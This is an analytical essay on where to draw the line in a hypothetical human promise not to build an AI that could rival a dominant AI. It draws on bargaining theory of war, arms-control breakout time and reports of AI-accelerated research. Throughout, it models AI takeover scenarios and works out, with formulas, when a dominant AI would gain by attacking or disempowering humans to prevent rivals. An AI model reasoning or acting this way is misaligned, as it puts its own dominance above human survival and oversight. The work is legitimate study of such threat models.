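# Where to draw the line in a human promise not to build a rival AI

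## The promise and why it needs a line

A promise not to build a rival AI is a hypothetical commitment that humans would make to an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that had grown too strong for any human institution to overrule. Humans would still have the computers, engineers and knowledge to build AI, but they would agree not to build another one that could threaten the first AI's position. No AI holds such a position today, and no such offer exists.

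The strong system is the *dominant AI*. A *rival AI* is any AI that could threaten its position, whether alone or with human help. Humans would be giving up only rivals, so the promise needs a boundary, *the line*, between the AI development they may continue and the AI development they may not. Diplomats and AI researchers have written a good deal about comparable boundaries in agreements between states. Very little seems to exist on where this one should run, and most of what one can say about it is inference from related work in bargaining theory, arms control and AI research.

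### Some basic terms

Most present-day AI systems are built around a *model*, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During *training*, a computer runs the model on many examples, scores each output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, and they often learn what it can do only by trying it out afterwards. An engineer who promises not to build a rival AI may therefore not know beforehand which side of the line the finished system will fall on.

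Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and *computing power* is the capacity to do it. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. If a chip performs 10^15 FLOP a second, ten thousand such chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. That total measures the work that went into a model, not the model's *capability*, which is what it can do when someone uses it, such as write working software, plan a military campaign, or design a better AI.

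Superintelligence is a level of capability, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". It differs from dominance, which is the power to overrule others. An AI could in principle dominate people by controlling weapons or factories without being better than them at nearly everything, although most writers assume that superintelligence and dominance would come together.

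The word "wants" can mislead when applied to such an AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. The case for a promise requires only that the AI have preferences in this sense.

### The argument from a second superintelligence

The best-known explanation of why a dominant AI would care whether humans build another one comes from Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns against building superintelligence. His post concerns an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. He first argues that such an AI would destroy humanity as a by-product of using the energy in living things and in the sun. He then adds a separate reason, which would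 hold even if the first did not.

Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another if left alone. The second might stand a chance against the first even if humans by themselves would not. The first could prepare by building all its infrastructure to withstand whatever humans produce next, or it could watch humans closely enough to catch every attempt, while clever people try to get around the surveillance. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than either option.

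He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky restate the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another superintelligence might force the first to divide the universe's resources with it, or might destroy it. The first AI does not control when humans will build one, so it faces a deadline, which could push a young AI into acting before it is ready. They write that the AI can escape this deadline by permanently removing humanity's ability to build competitors, or by becoming so strong that no later superintelligence could inconvenience it even slightly. They doubt that the second option is always available, since some attacks may always take substantial resources to defend against. They also apply the reasoning to a coalition of superintelligences whose members have already agreed how to split what they can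 reach and would have to split it again with a newcomer.

Researchers disagree about how strong this reason is. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* grants that killing most people might help an AI that humans still threaten slightly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a large enough lead could keep humanity alive using few resources, even accounting for the dangers humans might later pose. Much of the disagreement is over how many resources it would take to police them.

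The promise adds an option that Soares does not consider, in which humans restrain themselves from building a rival. If the dominant AI could rely on them to do so, it would have less to gain by removing them. But the promise addresses only the fear of a rival. An AI that wanted the energy in the biosphere badly enough would take it whatever people had promised. The promise could change the decision only of an AI that has some use for humans or some slight regard for them, and whose main reason not to leave them alone is what they might build.

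The promise also falls short of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to seek, which is to take away humans' *ability* to build competitors. Under a promise, humans keep much of that ability but agree to limit its use, so the dominant AI needs grounds for believing them.

### What would make the promise believable

A *commitment* is an act by which a party limits its own later choices. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), it is credible when other actors believe that the party will follow through. Even if humans were sincere, the dominant AI would act as though they had promised nothing if it doubted them. Others might believe a promise because the promiser will still be better off keeping it when the time comes, because the promiser no longer has the means to break it, or because they would discover a breach early enough to respond.

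Commitments also differ in whether they depend on what others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws this distinction and illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If one player commits to cooperate unconditionally, the other still does better by betraying him, but if he commits to cooperate only when the other does, the other no longer gains by betraying him.

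Applied to the dominant AI, this favours a conditional promise. If humans promised never to build a rival under any circumstances, the AI would benefit however it treated them. If they promised not to build one for as long as it left them unharmed, it would have something to lose by harming them. But the condition has force only while humans could still build a rival, or at least seriously try, and Soares argues that this ability puts them in danger. A line that removed the ability entirely would be safer for the AI but would leave humans with nothing to withhold if the AI harmed them.

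Another difficulty is that when one side is gaining strength, the other has little reason to believe its promise to keep the present bargain later. Mohseni takes this point from the theory of war and applies it to an AI that is overtaking humans. The same reasoning applies to humans who keep improving the AI they are still allowed to build. Each permitted advance could bring them closer to the point where they would gain by breaking the promise, and how close they can get depends on where the line is drawn.

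None of this works unless the parties agree on what counts as a breach. Without that agreement, the dominant AI cannot watch for violations or respond to them, and an honest laboratory has to guess what it has promised. The promise therefore needs a line that both can apply in practice.

### Four demands on any line

A line that could support the promise has to meet four demands, which follow from what each side needs out of the bargain.

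*Coverage* is the requirement that the line prohibit every AI that could threaten the dominant AI, however people make it, whether in one enormous training run or by joining smaller systems that looked harmless. The dominant AI has the most obvious stake in coverage, because one missed rival may be enough to overturn its position. A promise that covers nine out of ten ways to build a rival may therefore be worth little to it.

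*Permissiveness* is the demand that the line leave humans something worth having. Medicine, science and ordinary commerce already use AI, and people would want to keep those uses and add to them. A permissive line also helps the dominant AI, because the more a promise takes away, the more somebody stands to gain by breaking it. Humans have another reason to insist on permissiveness, which is that a party able to bind itself invites others to demand that it do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could convince other countries that it would not trample them with powerful AI, raises the concern that the power to make such commitments might help adversaries coerce it into particular ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also notes that tools for making commitments can enable extortion. A dominant AI that had obtained one concession could demand another,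 so humans would want to know from the start what they get to keep.

Both sides must also be able to tell whether the promise forbids an act. This requirement is called *decidability*. A human developer needs the answer before starting work, the dominant AI needs it in time to respond, and their answers must agree. Even good surveillance is not enough, because an observer can watch every step of a project and still not know whether the promise forbids it. States have not yet agreed on such a line even among themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours international agreements that would define "AI capabilities of concern", but it lists as an open research question which capabilities countries should agree are too dangerous to spread.

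The last demand is *stability*, which requires the line to keep its meaning as technology changes. A limit on training computation can fail this demand even if nobody changes its wording. Suppose the parties set the limit at one-thousandth of the computation needed to produce a rival, and better methods halve the amount needed every year. After ten years, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of 1,024, so work that was harmless when the parties made the promise can now produce a rival without exceeding the limit.

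It is easy to satisfy some of these demands by giving up another, as two extreme wordings show.

A promise to build "no dangerous AI" would have complete coverage, because anything that could threaten the dominant AI is by definition dangerous to it. It would also leave harmless systems legal and apply to whatever technology comes along. But nobody can use these merits, because the wording fails on decidability. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a large model to design drugs. Even if the dominant AI inspects every chip and every line of code, the two sides can still disagree about whether "dangerous" refers to the model as it stands or to what a skilled team could turn it into, and about whether a small chance of danger counts. Somebody would have to rule on such questions. If the dominant AI does, humans have in effect promised to stop whatever it later tells them to stop, and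 if humans do, they can interpret the promise away whenever it becomes inconvenient.

"No computers" is the opposite case. An inspector could settle most cases by looking, with a few exceptions (the controller in a washing machine, perhaps). Nobody can train a model without computers, so coverage is about as good as it can be. The wording would also age well, at least until somebody made thinking machines out of something that nobody calls a computer. But hospitals, power grids and food supplies all run on computers. A reader commenting on Soares's post suggested that a superintelligence would find it easier to destroy human technology than to kill everyone, since eight billion cavemen would not build a rival any time soon. The commenter then conceded that the outcome might be just as bad for most people, who depend on a global supply chain to stay alive. Humans who promised to give up computers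 so that the dominant AI would let them live would be doing this to themselves, and many of them would die.

Any line worth proposing has to fall between these two and meet one demand slightly less well so that it can meet another well enough.

### Who would be promising

So far "humanity" has meant a single party that makes a promise and keeps or breaks it. But humanity is some two hundred states, many firms and several billion people, and the dominant AI has to worry about any of them with the means to build a rival. Suppose 1,000 groups have the means, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the promise through a given year. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. These figures are invented, and real groups influence one another, but the example shows why the good faith of most people would not reassure an AI that a single breach could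 endanger.

Agreements among the groups could help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that a set of one-sided conditional promises can be equivalent to a joint unconditional one, so states might each promise to hold back provided the others do. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that countries acting together may have stronger mechanisms available than one acting alone. Secret projects could undermine these agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that countries may be unable to trust one another not to run such projects unless early agreements prevent that situation. As one example of a remedy, it proposes that the major powers track the location of all AI chips, which would make a secret data centre much less likely. Such tracking would let a dominant AI check on states and large firms, but it would do less about small groups if they ever became able to build a rival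 with ordinary equipment.

The groups would not bargain from equal positions either. In Mohseni's analysis, only those who control chips and data centres gain leverage over an AI, and everyone else depends on how they are treated by those who do. The handful of states and companies that make advanced chips could do more than anyone to keep the promise, by refusing to supply those who would break it. But they could also negotiate a line that protects their own AI work and forbids most of everyone else's.

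## What makes an AI a rival

A definition of "rival" should start from how a new system would affect the dominant AI's power. The AI has little reason to care about the system's design except where it affects whether the AI would keep its position. If humans wrote the promise as a list of forbidden designs, such as models above a certain size, the list could ban an enormous weather-forecasting model that might not affect the AI's position. It could also allow a small program that endangers the AI by finding flaws in the software the AI runs on.

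Theorists of war define a side's power as its chance of winning if a fight breaks out. By that definition, a rival is an AI whose arrival would lower the dominant AI's chance of winning, whether the new AI fought for itself or for humans. Taken literally, this standard covers too much, because even a good harvest or a better radio would help humans enough to lower that chance slightly. The definition has to specify how large a drop counts, and the theory of how states bargain before wars gives a way to estimate that.

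### Why either side would prefer a deal

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, when both would do better to agree on the outcome beforehand and avoid the damage. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

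In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this *bargaining model of war* to humans and AIs. The two sides dispute a pot of resources whose size is set to 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p*. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war is therefore worth *p*(1−*d*) to the AI and (1−*p*)(1−*d*) to humans. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses the same payoffs for two states.

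The AI will accept any share of at least *p*(1−*d*), since fighting would get it no more. Humans will accept any division that leaves them at least (1−*p*)(1−*d*), so the AI can take at most 1−(1−*p*)(1−*d*). Goldstein gives the upper end of the range as (1−*p*)(1−*d*), but that is the smallest share humans would accept. In his example of an even contest that destroys a fifth of the pot, both ends of his range would be 0.4, whereas the AI's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The correct range always has width *d*, because peace saves what war would have destroyed and the two sides can divide that saving.

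Suppose a dominant AI would win a war against humans 99 times in 100, and the war would destroy 5 per cent of what is at stake. War is then worth 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 of the total to the AI and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 to humans. Humans would refuse any deal that gave them less than 0.95 per cent, and the AI would rather fight than leave them more than 5.95 per cent. A peaceful deal would therefore leave humans between about 1 and 6 per cent.

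Most of the upper figure comes from the damage the AI expects to avoid. The most the AI would leave the humans is 1−*p*(1−*d*), which equals (1−*p*) + *pd*. The first term, the humans' chance of winning, is 1 percentage point, and the second, the avoided damage, is nearly 5 points. An AI that could win the same war without damage would concede only 1 point.

Dominance may be impossible to split in this way, since either somebody can overrule the AI or nobody can. Fearon doubts that such all-or-nothing disputes explain many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell adds that even if the prize is indivisible, the two sides could award it by a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result. This suggests that humans could in principle accept an AI's dominance in return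 for resources and safety, and that the hard part would be making either side stick to the terms.

The sides also have to roughly agree on their chances of winning. Suppose humans finish a new system and believe it gives them a 10 per cent chance, while the AI still puts its own chance at 99 per cent. Humans would demand at least 9.5 per cent of the pot and the AI would offer at most 5.95 per cent, so no deal would satisfy both. Talking may not help because, as Fearon points out, each side can gain by misrepresenting its strength. Humans might exaggerate what their system can do to get better terms, or understate it so that the dominant AI would leave it alone.

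AI makes such misjudgements more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI as they can count planes or missiles, so governments will tend to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs have no past wars with each other to learn from, and may analyse the same evidence quite differently. The dominant AI and a human laboratory could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a system is a rival.

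### Humans as the rising side

Even if both sides know the odds, a bargain that suits them today may fail because the odds are about to change. In the bargaining model, a *power shift* is a change in *p* over time. The side that expects to become weaker may start a *preventive war*, an attack meant to stop the other side from growing stronger. Goldstein cites Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as an example.

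Fearon argues that growth alone does not explain such wars, because the rising side could avoid an attack by offering concessions now and more later. But as described earlier, the declining side has little reason to believe what a rising side promises for later.

Goldstein treats AIs as the rising side. He expects their power to grow because more data and computing power improve models, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI can help build the next AI. Once an AI is dominant, humans might become the rising side by building a rival. The same forces could make the rival more powerful, but the dominant AI can use them too, so the balance shifts towards humans only if the rival narrows the gap with the dominant AI.

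Powell's analysis shows how large a shift would be enough to provoke an attack. Suppose humans' chance of winning will rise by an amount Δ before the next round of bargaining and then stay there. If the dominant AI attacks now, it can expect *p*(1−*d*) of the resources in every round from now on. If it waits, the most it can get is the whole pot for a single round. After that it has to leave humans at least (1−*p*+Δ)(1−*d*), because their position has improved. An AI that cares nearly as much about distant rounds as about the present one will give little weight to one good round, so it prefers to attack if

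*p*(1−*d*) > 1 − (1−*p*+Δ)(1−*d*).

The terms containing *p* cancel, which leaves Δ(1−*d*) > *d*. If war destroys 5 per cent of the pot, the AI attacks when it expects the humans' chance to rise by more than 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percentage points.

On the earlier figures, humans who start with a 1 per cent chance and gain 5.3 points will have a chance of about 6.3 per cent. They will then refuse any share below roughly 6 per cent of the pot, which is also the most the AI would concede today rather than fight. If humans become any stronger, the AI will have to give up more later than it would lose by fighting now.

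Applying Powell's condition to the promise makes a system a rival if its arrival would raise the humans' chance of winning a war against the AI by more than *d*/(1−*d*), where *d* is the share of the pot that the war would destroy. Neither Powell nor Goldstein proposes this definition. The threshold falls as war becomes less destructive, which is uncomfortable for humans. If war would destroy 1 per cent of the pot, a shift of about 1 point is enough to make the AI attack, and if it would destroy 0.1 per cent, a shift of about 0.1 points is enough. An AI that could win with little destruction would therefore treat almost any progress as a rival in the making.

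The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell compares the shift between one round of bargaining and the next with what peace would save in that time. If humans gained 1 point per round for ten rounds, they would end up much stronger without ever jumping 5.3 points. They could also offset each gain by accepting worse terms while they were still weak. There is no time for this when the shift is sudden. Goldstein's historical examples of sudden shifts include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904. A rival AI could arrive just as suddenly, because a laboratory may have nothing dangerous until the day it finishes training the model.

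A line can itself shift power, depending on what it permits. Powell discusses disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Whoever gives up such a thing is less able to resist later demands. Goldstein finds the same problem in a bargain over whether AIs may improve themselves, since allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited power shift. Likewise, a line that allows humans to do some AI work allows a limited power shift toward humans.

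That need not rule out a deal. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger has limited room to grow and is unlikely to overtake the leader. A dominant AI could therefore tolerate humans becoming somewhat stronger if the line reliably stopped them from growing much stronger. It would have more reason to worry about a line that permitted very little at first but set no limit on where the permitted work could lead.

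### How much risk is worth bearing

No line will reduce the chance of a rival to zero, so the dominant AI must decide how much risk to accept. Powell describes a related choice faced by states, which may prefer to fight, even without a power shift, if maintaining their defences indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

A simple inequality can express the dominant AI's version of this choice. No published work seems to use it for this purpose, and the figures below are invented. Let *V* be what its position is worth to the AI, and let *q* be the chance that human AI development ever costs it that position. Let *K* be the full cost of removing humans' capacity to build AI. *K* includes the resources the AI would spend, the danger that the attack would go wrong, and anything it would lose along with the humans, such as useful work or some slight satisfaction it takes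 in their existence. Leaving humans alone has an expected cost of *qV*, so the AI does at least as well by tolerating them if

*qV* ≤ *K*, or equivalently *q* ≤ *K*/*V*.

Suppose removing the capacity to build a rival would reduce the value of the AI's position by 1 per cent. The AI can then tolerate a 1 per cent chance of ever losing that position. If it looks 1,000 years ahead and spreads this chance evenly over them, it can tolerate a chance of about 1 in 100,000 each year. This limit covers everybody who might build a rival, so if 1,000 separate groups were able to build one that was certain to win, the AI could tolerate a yearly chance of only about 1 in 100 million from each group.

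How much risk an AI could accept depends heavily on how long the promise must last. An AI that expected to be beyond all challenge in 20 years would need the promise to hold only until then, and could tolerate a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000 that it fails. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar point about states that fear American AI. If they expect the American advantage to be temporary, assurances need to last only until the situation changes.

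A long horizon also weakens the promise through what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the type shift problem. The intentions a government signals today may disappear when new people take office or the same people change their minds. Over 1,000 years, every human who made the promise would die, and the dominant AI would have to judge successors whom nobody can yet describe. It might therefore care less about whether today's leaders are sincere than about what the line would stop later leaders from doing.

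The inequality leaves out the resources needed for surveillance. If the AI has to spend *M* on it to keep the risk down to *q*, it will tolerate humans only when *qV* + *M* ≤ *K*. Soares's claim that killing everyone would be easier than policing them implies that *M* alone may exceed *K*. A line that was easy to check would reduce *M*, which would help humans even if it did not make a breach less likely. However, *K* may be smaller than the resources needed to kill everyone, because an AI that only wanted to stop humans from building a rival might destroy the factories that make advanced chips and leave most people alive.

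The calculation also assumes that losing to a rival means losing everything and that the AI is risk-neutral. If it expected to bargain with the newcomer and keep half of what it had, it could tolerate twice the chance. If it strongly disliked gambling with its position, it would tolerate less. The real quantities are unknown, and humans might be able to learn them only from the AI.

### A rival to one AI and not to another

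Every quantity in these conditions depends on the dominant AI as well as on the system that humans build, so the same system can be a rival to one dominant AI and not to another. Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that a new system gives humans a strength of 1 where they previously had almost none. They would have 1 chance in 11, or about 9 per cent, against a dominant AI of strength 10, but only about a tenth of a per cent against one of strength 1,000. If war would destroy 5 per cent of the resources in either case, a system must raise humans' chance of winning by more than 5.3 percentage points to count as a rival. The new system is therefore a rival to the weaker AI but not to the stronger one.

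An inspector could know everything about a system and still be unable to tell whether it was a rival, because that also depends on how strong the dominant AI is. The dominant AI has mixed reasons to tell her. Claiming to be vulnerable could help it argue for a wider ban but might show its enemies where to attack. Claiming to be invulnerable would discourage attacks but weaken its case for forbidding anything.

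An AI so strong that no later system could trouble it would have no rivals and would not need the promise. Before it reaches that point, however, growth may make an AI less tolerant of human systems, because it may also make humans easier to remove. Suppose a certain human system has a 0.5 per cent chance of displacing the AI, and removing the humans' capacity to build such systems would lose the AI 1 per cent of the value of its position. The AI leaves the humans alone because it would lose more by attacking than it would protect. Later the AI becomes ten times harder to displace, so the chance falls to 0.05 per cent, but the relative loss from an attack falls a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. The AI now has a reason to attack that it did not have before, even though the same system is less dangerous to it.

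The dominant AI could also become weaker. An accident might destroy many of its data centres, or a coalition of AIs that had acted as one might split. Systems that humans had built openly and in good faith could then become rivals even though nobody had changed them. If the promise forbade "any system that could threaten the dominant AI", humans would immediately be in breach, perhaps without knowing it.

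A usable promise needs a fixed description of the prohibited systems in place of this shifting relation. The parties could choose a description that fitted well at first. But as the dominant AI's strength changed, the description would either forbid systems that had become harmless or permit some that had become dangerous, unless the parties had also agreed on a way to revise it.

### When humans have little to bargain with

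The bargaining model works less well as the gap between the sides widens. Goldstein restricts it to a wide middle range of AI power. AIs far weaker than humans pose little risk, and he thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to AIs that are dramatically stronger, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. As the gap grows, the stronger side's losses from the conflict approach zero.

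According to the formulas, if the AI would win a war 9,999 times in 10,000 and the war would destroy only 0.1 per cent of the resources at stake, humans could hope to keep between about 0.01 and 0.11 per cent of them. If those resources were the sun's energy, even that share would far exceed what humans use today. But if winning were only slightly easier for the AI, it would have no reason to leave humans anything.

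A dominant AI lies near or beyond the top of Goldstein's range, since no human institution can overrule it. Bargaining theory still applies to it only if humans can do something that it would make concessions to avoid. Building a rival AI may be the most important such action, and perhaps the only one.

Mohseni examines how the humans' bargaining position changes as an AI grows more capable. Unlike Goldstein, he asks when a peaceful deal would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI existed. A deal can fall short of this standard even if humans prefer it to war. He finds that if the AI does not care about humans at all, humans need *leverage* to get a deal that meets the standard, and that leverage has only two sources.

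One source is the AI's dependence on what humans supply. Mohseni writes θ for the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help, so its dependence is 1−θ. The other is γ, the damage that humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. Humans also need a certain share of resources, *x*ₕ, to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will accept a deal that leaves them better off than that only if

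(1−θ) + γ > *x*ₕ.

Suppose AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, humans then need 5 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 2 per cent of its productivity without humans, and they could destroy the equivalent of 4 per cent of its output, their leverage is 6 per cent, so a deal that meets the standard can exist. If the AI's potential output then grows fourfold while the damage humans can do stays the same in absolute terms, that damage falls to 1 per cent of output and their leverage falls to 3 per cent. The AI would then prefer no deal to any that left humans as well off as before.

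The decline is not inevitable. Mohseni assumes that dependence falls as AI becomes more capable, and says he has not shown it. In his model, though, a given amount of damage does shrink relative to the output of an AI that keeps growing. To keep γ constant, humans would have to become more dangerous at the same rate as the AI became more productive. His conclusion also applies only to an AI that does not care about humans. An AI that cared enough would leave them a good share even if they had no leverage.

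A promise not to build a rival gives up part of γ. Most of the harm that humans could do to a dominant AI, such as bombing its data centres or cutting its power supply, would matter less as the AI grew and spread. A rival AI might be the one means of imposing costs that could keep pace with it, because the methods that made the dominant AI stronger might make the rival stronger too.

This goes against Mohseni's own advice. He recommends that humans keep the ability to make AI worse off if bargaining fails, because they will have no other leverage once AI stops depending on them. He also recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt its progress, since any later arrangement will reflect its greater bargaining power. Both recommendations count against making the promise early or without getting something in return.

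The conditional promise described earlier would partly address this concern. Mohseni's γ measures what humans can do if bargaining fails, and under that promise they could still build a rival then. They would lose this leverage completely if they gave what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a party to do the harm later, such as dismantling every chip factory and deleting all their research.

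Humans might also try to keep kinds of leverage that threaten the AI less. In the tolerance inequality, leverage helps humans if it raises *K*, the amount the AI would lose by removing their capacity, and hurts them if it raises *q*, the chance that they will displace the AI. Valuable work that only humans can do raises only *K*, as does the ability to cause damage that would take the AI many resources to repair but could never overturn its position. The capacity to build a rival raises *q*, and it raises *K* only if humans could use it while they were under attack. If they would need ten years to build a rival and the AI could disable their laboratories in a week, the capacity would give the AI a reason to attack without increasing what it would lose by attacking. If they could build one in a few days, they would have a deterrent, but the AI would also have almost no time to respond to a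 breach.

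## Systems that are not rivals but could become or build one

If humans promised only not to build a rival AI, a laboratory could buy the chips, hire the staff and train a model for months without breaking the promise. It would break the promise only once the model could threaten the dominant AI. The dominant AI would then learn of the breach when it already faced the rival the promise was meant to prevent, and any penalty it had threatened would be harder to carry out.

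The promise therefore has to cover *precursors* as well as rivals. Precursors are systems, stocks of hardware or bodies of knowledge that are no threat by themselves but shorten the time needed to produce a rival. Which precursors the promise should cover depends mostly on how quickly humans could get from them to a rival. If the dominant AI needs three months to notice and stop a breach, it can tolerate any starting point from which humans would need more than three months to produce a rival. Diplomats applied the same reasoning to Iran's nuclear programme.

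### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

Power reactors typically run on uranium that is less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. A country with centrifuges and a stock of reactor fuel has no bomb but has done part of the work of making one, a condition specialists call *nuclear latency*. *Breakout time* is how long such a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long humans would need to get from what the promise permits to a working rival.

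In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, at that level. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), Iran could also install only 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type, and its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, rose from two or three months to twelve. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) notes that the agreement did not mandate a breakout time of a year. American negotiators wanted other countries to have enough time to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb, and they looked for limits on machines and material that would provide it. Inspectors can check such limits by counting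 centrifuges and weighing uranium, whereas they can't observe breakout time.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and by July 2019 Iran had begun to exceed its limits. Breakout time had fallen to three or four months by the end of 2020, and in March 2022 an American official estimated it at as little as one week. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Business Recorder's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* (2025) describes how the agreement formally ended that October, a few weeks after the United Nations restored its sanctions. A second war began in February 2026.

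Before the bombing, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026, they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A dominant AI that attacked human laboratories to stop a breach might likewise lose track of whatever survived.

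That missing stock matters because Iran had already enriched it to 60 per cent. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 3.67 per cent means removing about 809 of the others, reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988, and reaching 90 per cent means removing only 4 more. Counting atoms is a crude measure of the work, but it shows why, as Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports, the last step takes much less effort than reaching 60 per cent. A scale of AI capability could mislead in the same way, because a permitted system that scored two-thirds as high as a rival might need little more work to become one.

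Breakout time also had limits as a measure of danger. Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium into a bomb, which American intelligence thought in 2015 would take about a year, but it could do that work while it enriched. The Congressional Research Service adds that the one-year breakout estimate assumed Iran would use its declared sites, although American officials thought it more likely to use secret ones. One former official argued that the secret route would take longer. The dominant AI would face the same two risks, an open violation and a secret one. A laboratory that broke the promise openly would start from everything the line permits, but the AI might detect it at once. A hidden project would probably start with less, but its start would go unnoticed.

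### From response time to safety margin

The reasoning can be turned into a formula if one pretends that capability is a single number. Let *T* be the time the dominant AI needs to notice and stop a breach, and let *D* be the time in which human-built AI doubles in capability once humans stop holding back. If the line permits systems up to 1/*M* of a rival's level, the permitted systems have to double log₂*M* times to become a rival, which takes *D* log₂*M*. This has to be at least *T*, so the safety margin has to satisfy

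*M* ≥ 2^(*T*/*D*).

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. Task length is not the same as the power to threaten a dominant AI, but if that power grew at the same pace, an AI that needs three months to respond would require a margin of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, so humans could go up to 59 per cent of a rival's level. An AI that needs twelve months would require a margin of 2³ = 8, and humans would have to stop at 12.5 per cent. If it needed only a week, a margin of 1.04 would be enough.

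Humans would therefore benefit from being easy to monitor. Each month this cuts from the AI's response time raises the level they may build up to, even if nobody's intentions change.

The calculation assumes that people who break the promise would advance as fast as today's whole industry. A small secret group would probably be slower, which makes the margin generous. But the calculation also assumes that *D* stays fixed, that systems work alone, and that a finished model doesn't change. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against these three assumptions.

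### AI that does AI research

If permitted systems can help build their successors, they shorten *D* for everyone who uses them. Anthropic now publishes a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the measure's scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic derived these figures from its internal records.

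The share of work done by AI doesn't show how much faster the work goes. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, spent August to October 2026 studying this with access to Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and says that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the improvement to using AI in research.

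These estimates are shaky. METR's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Still, suppose that AI research assistants cut the doubling time in the formula from four months to two. The margin would rise from 1.7 to 2.8 for a three-month response, and from 8 to 64 for a twelve-month response. A line that was safe when the parties drew it would then be far too high, even though no single system had crossed it.

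Forbidding any AI that can design its successor without human help may not solve this, because research can speed up substantially long before it is fully automated. METR (2026) argued that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked this possibility. Anthropic thinks present systems cannot design their successors alone mainly because they are worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

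Even a ban on systems that "lead" research would probably come too late. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long and so go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speedup is higher, although it measures improvement in the models rather than hours of work. The difference suggests that much of the speedup comes from help with tasks that people still direct, and Diario Popular reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants.

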